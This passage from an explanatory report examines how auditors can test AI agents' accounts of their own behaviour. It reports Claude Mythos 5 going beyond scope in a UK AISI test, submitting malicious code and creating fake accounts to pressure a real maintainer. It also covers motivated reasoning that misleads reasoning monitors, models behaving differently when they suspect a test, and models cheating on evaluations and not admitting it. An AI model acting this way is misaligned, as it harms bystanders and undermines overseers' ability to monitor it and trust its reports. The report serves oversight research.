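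These are also the situations in which answers are hardest to check. Whatever stops the auditor from running the month-end task also stops them from checking what the agent said about it. The prediction is harder to make, too. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests of agents, the models saw only the opening state of each task, so they had to forecast a long interaction that depended on other people and on tools. When looking for unexpected causes, the auditor can test those the agent names but can't tell what it left out. Deleting a line from the prompt can't remove some possible causes, such as an unspoken suspicion that the situation is a test.

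Running the agent on similar but safer scenarios is a partial solution. Blandfort and Pawar tried newly written scenarios, which mostly predicted behaviour in the real tests poorly. The exception was the test of whether agents resort to acts such as blackmail, where the correlation was 0.56. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that a substitute scenario is informative, although it can be.

### Easy cases as a proxy for hard ones

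Nearly all the evidence about self-explanations comes from cases in which researchers could have found the answer by rerunning the model. *Would this change your answer?* defends tests on such cases as a proxy for cases nobody can check. It argues that explanations matter most where nothing else can check them, but that a test needs known answers to score against. Researchers should therefore build tests with known answers whose questions resemble the ones people need answered, such as why a model did something unusual. A method that does well on these tests deserves somewhat more trust in uncheckable cases, while failure is a bad sign because they are probably harder.

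Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on testing its models, show the need for such a proxy. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use readings of the models' internal activity to investigate questions such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody knows the true answers, and the cards mostly present these readings with warnings about how far to trust them.

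The proxy is useful only to the extent that prompt edits can reveal the causes that matter in the real case. Many of CHIVE's experiments depend on how a model interpreted an ambiguous sentence, which gives them some connection to the model's internal workings. They reveal less about goals or suspicions that no particular sentence produced.

An auditor can increase the overlap by building a proxy from the same job. For the expense agent, the auditor could ask how it would handle 100 individual claims, check the answers by running it on copies of those claims, and only then ask about the month-end task. If the agent is often wrong about single claims, its account of a whole day's work deserves little weight. Even if it is nearly always right, the auditor still has to allow for the real task being longer and moving money.

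### Reading internal activity instead of asking

Another approach is to skip the agent's own account and examine its activations. *Would this change your answer?* compared three tools for doing this:

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
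- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks the activations down into features, each with a short description of what it seems to represent.

Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a specific edit would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It used either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of one of the tools. The tools could read activations but not change them, because an observer who could intervene would in effect be running the experiment.

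None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as observers. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The observers did take the tools' output into account. Sometimes a tool revealed a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised, but misleading or incomplete output cancelled out these gains.

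The same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier experiments, where researchers had planted a behaviour through narrow training and the auditor had to find it. The paper attributes the difference to the anomalies that planted behaviour tends to leave. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually already visible in the prompt. The observer needs to know that it is linked to the behaviour, and the tools rarely show this. Among claims whose edits did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent.

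It is unclear whether better tools would help. The link may not be present in the activations, in which case finding it would require examining the network's weights or circuits. It may also be present but not revealed by current tools, or observers may need better guidance on using those tools.

Supporters of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other experiments to test. *Would this change your answer?* looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and a cause may be easier to guess once somebody has found it and described the behaviour clearly. An auditor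 can still apply the same check to an agent's own account by asking an outside model to suggest causes from the same transcript, then seeing whether the agent's account adds any that the outside model missed.

### Replaying a security incident

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to its task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI had allowed internet access for the test, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. The incident was discovered because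 security staff noticed unusual data leaving UK AISI's research systems, according to its *Incident Report*, and not because anyone asked the model.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters, so one hypothesis was that it attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* using edited replays. During long tasks, a program periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions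 so that nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the task allowed.

The added information changed the model's answers but not its behavior. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Mistaking a real target for a fake one can't be the whole explanation if the model keeps attacking when given the same information that leads it to say the target is real.

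Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These questions called for a judgement, and nobody asked the model "Would you attack?", so the experiment doesn't show that it would have predicted its own behaviour wrongly. But an auditor might easily take "this would harm a real person and is out of scope" to mean that the model would hold back, which would have been a serious mistake here. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed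 to test this.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found evidence of what they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated incidents in its own tests. This is a problem for monitors that read an agent's reasoning, because a false but reassuring account can make a harmful action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. Reasoning that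 doesn't mention harm is not evidence of safety either, since in 43 to 89 percent of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model, it never explicitly considered whether it might cause harm.

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

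| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

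The last two rows show how an agent's own account can help auditors even when it isn't proof. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 had the same score, but GPT-5.5's reasoning suggests that it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. This is only a hypothesis, because the reasons were sometimes mixed or hard to classify, but an auditor could test it by removing the obstacles in a simulation and running the model again.

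### When the model suspects a test

A replay is meant to show what an agent would do in the real situation, but it may not if the agent notices that the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that can distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, because it believes nobody can get hurt, while one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better.

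Some of the models often suspected that their tool results were fabricated or that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of the simulated challenges, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 percent for the rest, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the incident replays. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. It may have suspected a test without writing this down, or the question may have prompted it to work out the answer.

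Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. This difficulty is part of a wider trend. Based on pre-release tests of models, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

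An unedited replay should match the original run both in what the model does and in how often it voices suspicion that it is being tested. If suspicion is rare in the original logs but common in the replay, something about the replay is making the model suspicious. Auditors need to check the edits in the same way, since a summary that repeatedly states that a stranger is real may itself look like part of a test. If the model's behaviour changes after such an edit, the cause could be suspicion rather than the new fact.

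When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but its bad behaviour deserves more weight, even if the model says that everything is simulated. In the real incident, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of a fault in the model.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects their choices. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judging model scored the findings. In 43 percent of transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the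 effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card includes little or nothing about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down, or by how much. The objection seems right, and the CHIVE results are another reason for caution, since the tools seldom revealed cause and effect there. Running the same scenarios in versions that look more and less like tests would give a more direct estimate.

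### Asking models to account for what they did

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also tested whether models admit to cheating afterward. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, such as searching the internet for the solution. An automated monitor read the full record of each run, and every model it examined had tried to cheat at least sometimes. When the researchers asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described what they had done but said the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding.

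Investigators can use a model's admission to find the relevant part of a long log, but they have little reason to stop looking if the model denies cheating. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable substitute for their self-explanations, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason in writing, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question.

Developers have also begun to ask models to comment on safety documents about themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. A review like this is useful if it identifies a gap in the argument that people can then check. Claude's agreement with a reassuring conclusion would be much weaker evidence, given how often models understate their own bad behaviour. The report also lists as a limitation that models may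 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
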